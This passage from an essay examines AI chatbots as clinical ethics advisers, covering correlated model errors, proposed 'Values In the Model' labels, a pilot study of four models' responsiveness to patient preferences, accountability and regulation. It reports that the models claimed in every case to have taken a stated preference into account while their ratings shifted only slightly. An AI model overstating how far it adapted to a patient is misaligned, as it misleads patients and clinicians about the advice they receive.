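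A consultant under pressure to shorten stays can object, resign or go public. Families can't see a similar instruction in a hospital's software, and it would be unwise to rely on the software to reveal it. The nearest substitute for tenure is therefore to publish the instructions and have outsiders test the system as the hospital has set it up. The testers need independence too. Kohane calls it a "bizarre assumption" that AI companies can have or buy the ethical guidance they need for the whole world, since ethical frameworks differ from place to place.

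### Several models instead of several people

Committees include lay members because professionals share blind spots. An AI adviser could consult several models, or one model could play several parts. Whether this helps depends on how independent their mistakes are. If three models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10 percent of the time but looks more trustworthy than a single model.

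On questions with a right answer, different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts, and suggests that overlapping training data is one cause. Moral advice often rests on a forecast, such as Mr Adler's chance of coming off the ventilator, so three models could agree on a plan because they share a mistaken prognosis.

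Kim and colleagues also simulated how this affects people who depend on several models. Each of 20 firms used a language model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview, and about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would have got none, though this comparison ignores that some applicants may have been unsuitable. Similarly, a family with an unusual view of life support could ask several chatbots and be told each time that its view is mistaken.

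The evidence on values, however, suggests that models vary. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a questionnaire based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and more capable models differed more. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. Chandak and colleagues likewise found no sign that the models they tested varied less than the doctors in their study.

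These findings are compatible. Models can share factual errors and still weigh values differently, and models that differ can still lean the same way on average, as with the lower average weight on autonomy that Kohane reports. Disagreement within a panel of models could therefore show a user that a question is contested, but agreement should reassure the user only a little. A panel would also be a poor way to settle a contested question, because whoever chose the models and the voting rule would have decided much of the result. Chandak and colleagues call that choice "value-laden" in itself.

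Asking one model to adopt different personas adds less than consulting separate models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews research on models' moral judgement, notes that personas can change what a model concludes, so asking one to argue for the patient's sister may produce considerations that the first answer left out. But the persona would know only what Daniel had typed about her. In a small test, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) had an "ethics auditor" review GPT-5.2's recommendations for one heart patient under 13 sets of preferences, and the review changed none of the measures of how the model responded to those preferences. A good lay member of an ethics committee has a life outside the hospital and no job there to lose, and a patients' organisation can appoint that member. To get the same from an AI adviser, developers would have to include such people in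 writing its rules and judging its answers.

### Labels for values

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* makes the most concrete proposal for disclosing a model's leanings, a "Values In the Model" label. The paper appeared in NEJM AI on 22 January 2026, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Kohane led the work, and the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* lists Susan Wolf, an early advocate of due process in ethics committees, as a co-author.

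The label would work roughly like the one on packaged food. A large group of clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would first answer a set of cases in which values conflict. In one, a young woman in hospital with anorexia refuses food supplements. When asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 53 percent of clinicians gave priority to preventing harm and 47 percent to her autonomy. Fourteen language models also split. Testers would then put the same cases to each AI system and report which groups' answers its own resembled. A hospital might learn that a tool usually agrees with most insurers and disagrees with most patients. The developer would also have to disclose any viewpoint it had deliberately built in, such as a preference for more procedures.

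Basu collected the first data for such labels. He gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, both drawn from the records of patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. Each model saw each case once without a stated preference and 12 times with one, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". It rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

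| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change when the patient stated one | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 63% |

In every case with a stated preference, the models' responses included a claim to have taken it into account. Basu sees a mismatch between this claim and the small changes in the ratings. He puts the changes at 3 to 7 percent of the maximum, but on a scale where a rating can move by at most four points, they come to 13 to 27 percent. Some small changes may also be appropriate, since a recommendation that was already gentle doesn't need to change for a patient who wants gentle treatment.

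The first column rests on two answers per model, and nobody checked the models' self-ratings. Basu presents the study as a pilot, and no hospital should choose a tool based on these figures. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so one overall score might mislead. A useful label would need to report how much the tool responds to a patient as well as its starting position. Like a certificate, the label would apply to only one version. Mitsuyama and colleagues also want reports on models' ethics advice to include the version, its general tendency, its stated confidence and how often it repeats an answer.

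Labels need reference data. To supply it, *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international study, on the scale of the largest scientific collaborations, of how lay people and professionals make difficult medical decisions and how they think those decisions should be made. Their views on how decisions should be made are important because what doctors usually do may reflect habit or payment, and a model that matched it perfectly would repeat those influences.

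But even a complete map of opinion cannot show which opinion is right. If a label places a tool close to most patients in one country, a patient in the minority can learn that the tool will probably favour views she doesn't share, but she then needs another source of advice. The library also covers medicine, so it would be of little help in judging how a chatbot advises people on quarrels, affairs or ageing parents.

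### Who answers for bad advice

A clinical ethics consultant signs her note, and her hospital can retrain or dismiss her. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) can withdraw a certificate she obtained dishonestly, and a family can ask her to explain herself. A language model can write an apology or a promise to do better, but that does not mean anyone has accepted responsibility. *The Geometry of Language* (Astobiza, 2025) gives the example "I promise to deliver the results", which a model can write without intending to do anything.

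Researchers have paid little attention to this question. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a 2023 review by Benzinger and colleagues, collected the published reasons for and against such systems. Most concerned autonomy, because much of the literature was about programs that would predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Supporters hoped that predictions would make patients more likely to receive the treatment they would have chosen and ease the burden on surrogates. Critics feared that a prediction would treat a person as a statistic, make a surrogate who disagreed with it less confident, or leave staff with less practice in moral reasoning. Some also worried that hospitals would adjust the programs to suit their budgets. Few publications discussed accountability, and almost none discussed how people and machines would work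 together.

Of the five systems in the review, only METHAD existed. Benzinger and colleagues add that it is hard to show whether an AI system improves on human ethics support while researchers still disagree about how to measure human support. A later survey of German anaesthetists and internists, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, links the slow spread of AI in this field to the heavy responsibility and the need for empathy. A trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) said that morals and ethics stay "completely with us".

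That is a good rule for doctors, who can check an answer against the chart and have a professional duty to do so. It is less fair to Daniel, who may be asking in the middle of the night and doesn't know what he has left out. It would be better to divide responsibility by what each party could have known and changed. If the model routinely fails to ask who has the authority to decide, the developer could have found that by testing. If the hospital instructed the system to favour shorter stays, the hospital should be responsible for that. A doctor who acts on the advice without checking for a surrogate form is responsible for that, just as she would be after informal advice from a consultant.

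A hospital can easily offer an appeal because it already has a human ethics service. Anyone affected by an AI system's advice, including a relative who never used it, should be able to ask for a consultant who has not read the system's answer. Otherwise, the hospital could deflect objections by telling Ruth that an impartial program agreed with the doctor. A user of a public chatbot can only ask again or try another one, which is closer to a second opinion than to an appeal. Developers could at least have people read complaints about moral advice. A justified complaint could then lead to a correction for every user, though too late for the person who complained.

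### Whether any regulator checks moral advice

Regulators have so far paid more attention to chatbots that act as companions or therapists than to the quality of moral advice. In July 2026, Dutta Roy described a piecemeal response, with California acting alone through a law on companion chatbots and one company, Slingshot, withdrawing from the United Kingdom. A family would not learn from either how a chatbot weighs autonomy against protection from harm. An audit of a developer's security, or of whether its models could help someone build a weapon, would not cover that either. Value labels could show this, but Basu reports that the group that proposed them concluded that no existing organisation has the mix of expertise in AI, medicine and ethics needed to run them.

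Dutta Roy proposes an independent review council for mental health chatbots, with members drawn from users with experience of mental illness, clinicians, ethicists, young people's advocates and representatives of underserved communities. The council would publish its findings and could delay a product's launch. Companies would also have to monitor harm after launch, as drug makers do. Apart from its power to delay launches, the council resembles a hospital ethics committee with more outside members and a separate employer, which would meet the objection that most committee members work for the institution they judge.

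A council would still face the older dispute about authority. Dutta Roy argues that the main question is who has the standing to decide which values count, and by what process. He admits he doesn't know how to build the institutions this requires as fast as companies release products. A council could reasonably insist on practices that people with very different values accept, such as asking who has the right to decide, naming the source of a limit and disclosing who can read the conversation. If it also ruled on how much weight a chatbot should give to autonomy, it would be making for millions of people the kind of choice that critics already question when a committee makes it for one patient.
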